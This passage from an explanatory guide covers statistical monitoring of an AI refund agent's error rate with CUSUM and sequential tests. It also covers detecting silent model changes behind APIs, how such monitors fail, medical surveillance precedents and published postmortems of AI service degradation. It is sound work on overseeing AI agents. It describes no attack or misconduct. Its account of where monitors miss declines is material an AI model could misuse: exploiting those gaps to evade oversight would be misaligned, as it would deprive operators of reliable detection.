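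| Possible cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Run a model-change test; give the agent old refunds again | Use another model version or requalify the agent |
| Changed tool, prompt or software | Undo recent changes one at a time on old refunds | Restore the last good version |
| Harder requests | Compare error rates within each difficulty level | Send the hard requests to people |
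| Changed marking standard | Have today's checker mark old refunds again | Correct the standard or recalculate the baseline |

The shop can replay old refunds at once, with payments switched off, instead of waiting for new customers. If the agent still gets 2% of them wrong, harder requests or a new marking standard become more likely explanations for the alarm. The shop should draw a few hundred old refunds at random from its records, since 50 are too few to reliably tell a 2% error rate from a 6% one.

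The Claude Code case shows how a replay can mislead. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on 26 March, and added an instruction to write less on 16 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the engineers' own sessions. The engineers found the harm from the April instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A replay should therefore use the exact software customers use, including its settings and stored conversation history.

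Small replays can also suggest changes that didn't happen. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. One database function passed every test on one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign that the provider had silently changed something, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness is an equally good explanation. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that outsiders can rarely tell a new model from a change in the servers.

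### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Many agents use a model that another company runs, which they reach through an API, a connection for sending requests. The provider can change the model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap test for such changes. The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens.

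These numbers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages. For each token, it calculates the absolute difference between the average in an earlier set of replies and the average in a later set, then averages these differences across tokens. Repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two sets and recalculating the result shows how large it would be by chance alone.

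In a trial on 290 altered versions of five open models, the test scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the share of false alarms is unknown. To keep that share low, the researchers required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would flag an unchanged model more than once a day on average.

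*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the answer varies. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the model then mostly gives one of the two answers.

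The method finds such prompts by trying many short ones three times each, then records 50 answers to each of five chosen prompts. Later checks use three answers per prompt. An unchanged model will give three identical answers to an evenly split prompt a quarter of the time, so the method averages over all five prompts. It separated altered from unaltered models about as well as the earlier test, for $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, it found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes: requests for one Mistral model had begun to go to a different model.

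Both tests need a reference sample from before the change, so the shop has to start them while the agent is working normally. A positive result is a reason to replay old refunds rather than demote the agent, because it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at refunds. If the result is negative, the fault may still be elsewhere in the system. In the Claude Code case the API was unaffected, so neither test would have found the cause. The tests could also miss a fault that affects only some requests. In 2025, an Anthropic routing error affected up to 16% of requests to one model, which would change only two or three of the 15 answers in a daily check.

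### Returning to autonomous mode

After making a repair, the shop can use the sequential test to decide whether the agent is ready to return to autonomous mode. But errors recorded in approval mode aren't directly comparable with errors in autonomous mode. An approver judges a proposal in seconds, while complaints or database checks may reveal an autonomous error weeks later. An approver who corrects the agent halfway through a task also prevents the mistakes that would have followed. Some errors, such as sending a payment twice, can happen only when the system carries out the action.

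These differences can change the decision. If approvers notice 60% of errors, an agent that still errs on 6% of refunds will have a recorded error rate of 3.6%, and the sequential test will clear it about half the time. The shop should therefore have someone check the original proposals as thoroughly as it checks autonomous work. It can then return autonomy in stages, starting with small refunds and checking them fully afterwards, to look for errors that approval mode can't reveal.

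Whether the old baseline still applies depends on what the shop found:

- If the alarm was false and nothing has changed, the baseline stands.
- If the shop restored the previous version of the agent, the old baseline applies again, provided the requests and the marking are also the same.
- If the marking standard changed, the shop can mark a sample of old refunds by the new standard and calculate a new baseline from them.
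- If the agent has a new model, prompt or important tool, the shop should discard the old baseline.

The literature on authorisation treats the last case strictly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* doesn't assume that an agent keeps its authority after a relevant change to its model, memory or skills. *Making Agents More Consistent* counts moving a skill's reference version to a new model as a demotion, because the earlier comparisons no longer apply. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives an agent with no available reliability claim a separate status, which requires a remedy, a suspension or a documented decision to accept the risk.

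The shop can't use the requalification test to set the new baseline. A healthy agent makes only about three errors during the test, and the measured error rate is biased downwards, as in any trial an agent has to pass. The shop can keep 2% as a provisional figure, check every refund for the first few weeks, and then estimate the error rate from those checks.

The chart should restart without the total that set off the alarm, or the next error could set it off again. The new total doesn't necessarily have to be zero. Lucas and Crosier (2000), in *Fast initial response for CUSUM quality-control schemes*, consider a head start (a starting total above zero) especially valuable after an alarm.

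One false alarm is not a reason to raise the threshold, because the shop accepted a certain number of them when it chose the threshold. With an ARL0 of 24,600 refunds, the chance of two false alarms in a month is below 1%, so if that happens, the baseline is probably too low or the errors come in clusters.

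## Testing the monitor and learning from past cases

The formulas for false alarm rates and detection delays rest on assumptions that a real agent may not meet. A team should therefore test its monitor on simulated errors, old records and deliberately introduced declines in performance before using it to demote agents.

### Simulating a healthy agent

To estimate the ARL0, the shop can simulate refunds with random errors at the baseline rate, count the refunds until the chart gives a false alarm, and repeat. The standard deviation of these counts is about equal to their mean, so 100 repetitions give an estimate only to within about 20%, and 1,000 to within about 6%.

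The time to a false alarm varies widely around its average. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5.8 has an ARL0 of 24,600 refunds, or about eight months, but half of its false alarms come within 17,000 refunds and one in ten comes within 2,600. Managers who are given the eight-month average should also be told that the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is 11%. The time to detect a real change also varies. The chart takes 190 refunds on average to detect a rise to 6%, but about half of such rises take fewer than 165 and one in ten takes more than 330.

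Short simulations can give a false sense of precision. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested CUSUM charts on medical AI. In one test, a model read 100 cancer-free mammograms a day. After 60 days the researchers began filtering noise out of the images, which raised the share the model correctly cleared from 83.7% to 87.6%. The charts watched for changes in both directions. Under the stricter settings, few of the 1,000 runs had a false alarm in the first 60 days, so the researchers estimated the average time between false alarms by dividing the total number of healthy days by the number of false alarms.

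For one setting, this gave an average of 14,979 days between false alarms. The runs contained at most 60,000 healthy days, so that average is based on about four alarms, and the true value could be anywhere from 6,000 to 55,000 days. The strictest setting raised no false alarms, which by the rule of three shows only that its average is probably above 20,000 days.

The simulated data also need the right distribution shape. When Prathapan and colleagues used normally distributed scores, one setting gave a false alarm every 8,197 days. With scores from a simulated classifier that had the same average and standard deviation, it gave one every 1,038 days. The detection delay changed much less, from 184 to 160 days. False alarms come from unusual runs of bad scores, so they depend heavily on how often extreme scores occur, while delay depends mostly on the average.

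### Replaying old records and planting declines

Simulated errors are independent unless someone programs them otherwise. Old records contain real clusters of errors, busy days and late verdicts, so the shop should also run the chart on those records, using a threshold it chose beforehand. It will learn the most from checking whether the alarms coincide with faults that staff already know about.

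A replay is a weak test of the false-alarm rate, because few shops have enough history. In 300 days the agent settles 30,000 refunds, and a chart with an ARL0 of 24,600 has a 30% chance of raising no alarms in that time. A replay with no alarms shows only that the ARL0 is probably above 10,000.

To test detection, the shop can plant errors in the healthy records. Changing a random 4.1% of the correct entries to errors turns a 2% error rate into 6%. The threshold of 5.8 should then give average delays close to these:

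| Planted error rate | Refunds to an alarm | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,100 | 21 |
| 4% | 580 | 12 |
| 6% | 190 | 8 |
| 10% | 78 | 6 |

If the measured delays are much longer than expected, the scores or the code is probably wrong. The shop should also plant declines that build up gradually, affect only hard refunds, or come in clusters. For each kind, it should report the average and median delays, the slowest tenth of delays, and the share of declines that the chart missed for a month.

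Simulating a decline in performance can show that a chart is badly tuned. A CUSUM for daily scores subtracts an allowance from each deviation, normally half the shift it is meant to detect. In Prathapan and colleagues' first simulation, performance fell by 0.6 standard deviations, but two of the four charts subtracted a full standard deviation. Their running totals therefore tended to fall even after the decline, like those of the trust counters that give errors too little weight. One of these charts took 424 days on average to raise an alarm. By the standard approximation, an allowance of 0.3 standard deviations would have cut that to about 50 days with equally rare false alarms.

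Changing entries in a file tests the arithmetic but not the checkers. To test them, the shop can weaken a copy of the agent, for instance by removing a page of the returns policy, and give it old requests with payments switched off. The usual checkers then mark its work without knowing which copy did it. Dubey similarly planted failures in agents' runs to test automatic checks. The shop should also set off an alarm on purpose once, to see whether the payment system blocks the agent and whether anyone is free to approve refunds.

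### Signs of a bad monitor

A monitor that passed these tests can still stop working later. One sign is a series of alarms that nobody can confirm. With the threshold of 6.3 from the cost example, about three in four alarms should be true, so chance alone would make four in a row false only about once in 250 times. The likely causes are a baseline error rate that is set too low or linked errors. But a fault that engineers can't reproduce may still be real, as Anthropic found in the spring of 2026.

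A lack of recorded errors can also be a sign that the monitor has failed. A healthy refund agent has an error-free day about once a week, but the chance of three in a row is only 0.2%. If the record shows no errors for more than three days, the shop should check that verdicts are still reaching the chart before concluding that the agent has improved. It should make the same check if a payment tool fails for a whole morning and the chart's total doesn't change.

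The third sign is how staff respond to alarms. A shop can record how long staff take to act on each alarm, and how many alarms they close without opening a single refund. If staff routinely dismiss alarms, the real detection delay is the time it takes for a customer complaint to get their attention.

### The transplant programme at St George's

Medicine has more experience than the AI industry with deciding whether a run of bad results is bad luck. In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants over concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died, a death rate more than five times the national average.

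In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) reviewed all 371 transplants since 1986. Of these patients, 79 (21%) died within 30 days. Only five of the last ten died within that time, so the newspapers presumably counted deaths over a different period or put the cases in a different order.

The researchers applied seven tests, using a benchmark death rate of 15%. The CRAM (cumulative risk-adjusted mortality) chart adds up the difference between expected and observed deaths, and its limits come from the hospital's own data.

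| Test | First alarm at operation | Chance of a false alarm in the series | Alarm at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate differs from 15% | 16 | 17% | Yes |
| Average death rate exceeds 20% | 19 | 28% | No |
| Eight deaths in any ten operations | 230 | 0.2% | No |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | 2.3% | No |
| SPRT, 15% against 20% | 56 | 5% | Yes |
| CUSUM | 57 | 11% | Yes |
| CRAM chart | 104, for a fall in deaths | 25% | No |

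Four of the tests gave their first alarm for high mortality by 1990, a decade before the suspension. The only cluster of eight deaths in ten operations came in 1994. The record therefore contains good evidence that mortality had been above the benchmark, but much less evidence that it had recently risen. The same distinction applies to an agent, whose error rate may have been too high from the start or may have risen later.

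Five deaths in the last ten operations were weak evidence too. If the death rate had been a constant 15%, a cluster at least that bad would have begun about once every 280 operations. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the real false-alarm rate of the decision to suspend, because people chose what to test after seeing the bad results.

The programme may still have been unsound. Among the later patients, whose risk factors were on record, about twice as many had died as those factors predicted. The benchmark was also a guess, because the researchers found it surprisingly hard to establish a national average. The other British centres lost only 10.7% of their patients in the late 1990s. Poloniecki and colleagues recommend that each hospital set up a group to monitor deaths continuously, so that the rules are in place before a bad run begins.

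Any such monitoring would have been slow because there were so few operations. According to the article, the CUSUM chart would detect a rise in the death rate from 15% to 20% after 29 operations on average, but this must be a mistake. The chart needs at least ten deaths to reach its limit, and 29 operations would produce about six. The chart's settings imply an average of roughly 250 operations, which would have taken St George's more than nine years.

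### Shipman, Bristol and Massachusetts

Two British scandals prompted statisticians to ask whether a sequential test could have raised the alarm earlier. One involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his elderly patients, and the other involved the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many children died after heart surgery. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), prepared for the public inquiry into Bristol, found that 14% of the hospital's open-heart operations between 1991 and March 1995 ended in death, compared with 7% at 11 other centres. Bristol had 62 deaths, about 34 more than expected at a typical centre.

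Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test to both records. For children under one at Bristol, the test could have signalled once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was available. For Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, it could have signalled in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. That 12-year difference is a strong reason to choose the baseline early. The researchers also tested a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation.

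These results show that the records contained enough evidence, but we can learn little from them about how the test would perform in routine use. This is because the researchers already knew that both cases were disasters, and the control group was only one ordinary team of surgeons.

A study in Massachusetts comes closer to routine use. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues ran a risk-adjusted SPRT over 23,020 coronary bypass operations from 2002 to 2007. Each year, between 1.4% and 2.3% of patients died within 30 days, which is close to the refund agent's baseline error rate. The researchers set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling. Each month they estimated patients' risks from up to 11 months of earlier data, much as a working system would,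 and they reset every hospital's total at the start of each year.

The article compares the alarms with the state's official reports, which classified five of 83 hospital-years as having unusually high mortality. The test caught all five and raised one false alarm, in 2002, when the system still had little data for estimating risk. (The article says the test correctly cleared 79 of 80 hospital-years, but 83 minus five leaves 78, so the figure should be 77 of 78.)

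This is encouraging, but four of the five cases were the same hospital in consecutive years, so the test in effect detected only two bad hospitals. The official reports used the same deaths and risk factors as the test, so some agreement was to be expected. Matheny and colleagues also used records that the state had already checked by hand, and they acknowledge that the records in a live system would be less accurate.

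The state's first finding against the worst hospital became public at least two years after the operations, and the hospital later suspended its programme for a time. A monthly test could have warned the hospital privately much earlier, although the study doesn't measure how much earlier.

Pagel, Utley and colleagues, in *Real time monitoring of risk-adjusted paediatric cardiac surgery outcomes*, introduced charts of expected minus observed deaths at three British children's heart units. The charts covered 2,490 episodes of care and 66 deaths, and every unit finished within four deaths of its expected total. Staff found the charts useful and kept using them. The project is evidence that people will use such charts, but it doesn't show that the charts detect a decline, because no unit had clearly got worse.

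### From surgeons to agents

The scores, the adjustment for difficulty and the need to fix the rule in advance all carry over to agents. Steiner's risk-adjusted chart, for example, needs only a different estimate of risk. Most of the differences make monitoring easier for the shop, and the largest is volume. A Massachusetts hospital did about 280 bypass operations a year, while a refund agent settles about as many requests in three days. A shop can therefore set a much higher threshold than a hospital and still act within days.

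If one surgeon at a hospital gets worse, the others usually don't, so the hospital can use their results as a baseline for normal performance. A company whose agents all run on one model can't rely on this comparison, because a bad update can make all of them worse at once. The company can create a comparison group by leaving a few agents on the old version for a week or two after each update.

Unlike a hospital, the shop also knows when a decline is most likely, because it has the dates of the updates. After each update, it can check more refunds, restore the old version, and run both versions on the same requests. A hospital cannot repeat an operation on the same patient to compare a surgeon's current performance with last year's.

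Outcomes are harder to judge at the shop than at a hospital. Death within 30 days is rarely disputed, but whether a refund was correct often depends on who checks it. The shop therefore has to worry about whether its verdicts are reliable, while a hospital using the same methods would worry mainly about having too few cases.

### When AI services got worse

Some companies that run AI models have published accounts of how they found declines in their models' performance. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

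The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or syntax errors into code. The third began at about the same time and made some servers drop the most probable next word.

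Complaints jumped on 29 August, 24 days after the first fault began. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public investigation in the first week of September. It began correcting the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault started.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the three faults because they weren't sensitive enough and because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another, and nobody connected the jump in complaints with that day's load change.

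No shop could have detected the first fault early from its own refunds. Even if all the misrouted requests, 0.8% of the total, had gone wrong, the refund agent's error rate would have risen only from 2% to 2.8%. Evidence of a rise that small builds up about 19 times more slowly than evidence of a rise to 6%. Anthropic had far more requests to work with but no verdicts on most of them.

The errors would also have come in clusters, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to go back there. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one misrouted message. A separate chart for each type of server would have kept the errors from being diluted among healthy requests. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

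OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one, and that neither its own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown a decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users' setups had also become more complicated, and their conversations were running out of space more often, which forced the agent to continue from a summary. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from a change in the work, which a risk-adjusted chart is meant to account for.

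Of Anthropic's faults of spring 2026, the lowered reasoning setting lasted 34 days, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted 15, and the instruction to write less lasted four. Anthropic does not report what share of requests each fault affected. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. The instruction had been through weeks of testing with no sign of harm. The 3% drop that eventually exposed it is hard to detect, because two runs of 500 separate tasks with success rates near 80% typically differ by two or three percentage points by chance.

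By then Anthropic had lost some of its users' trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable.

OpenAI had a shorter episode in May 2026. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026), the head of Codex acknowledged on 15 May that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and a fix was complete the next day. The acknowledgement was a single social media post, so this episode is much less well documented than Anthropic's.

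Outright failures are far easier to detect than wrong answers. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to return errors, and the company announced six minutes later that it was investigating (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). It could respond that quickly because failed requests are recorded automatically. A wrong answer looks like any other answer until someone checks it. In 2025, when a comparable share of requests was affected at the peak, the company depended largely on customers to notice.

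### No field trial yet

None of the studies cited here tests CUSUM or the SPRT in the field as a trigger for demoting AI agents. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiments with stored answers, where the researchers made the changes themselves, and from simulations such as Prathapan and colleagues'. The post-mortems show that undetected declines happen, but none reports how a control chart would have performed on the same data.

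A company with many agents could fill this gap without using the chart to demote any of them. It would run the chart alongside its existing rule for several months and record when each would have triggered a demotion. Auditors who didn't know about the alarms would then check random samples of refunds from before and after each alarm. If agents degraded as often as in the cost example, 200 of them would provide about 700 declines a year to study, while the Massachusetts study had two bad hospitals.
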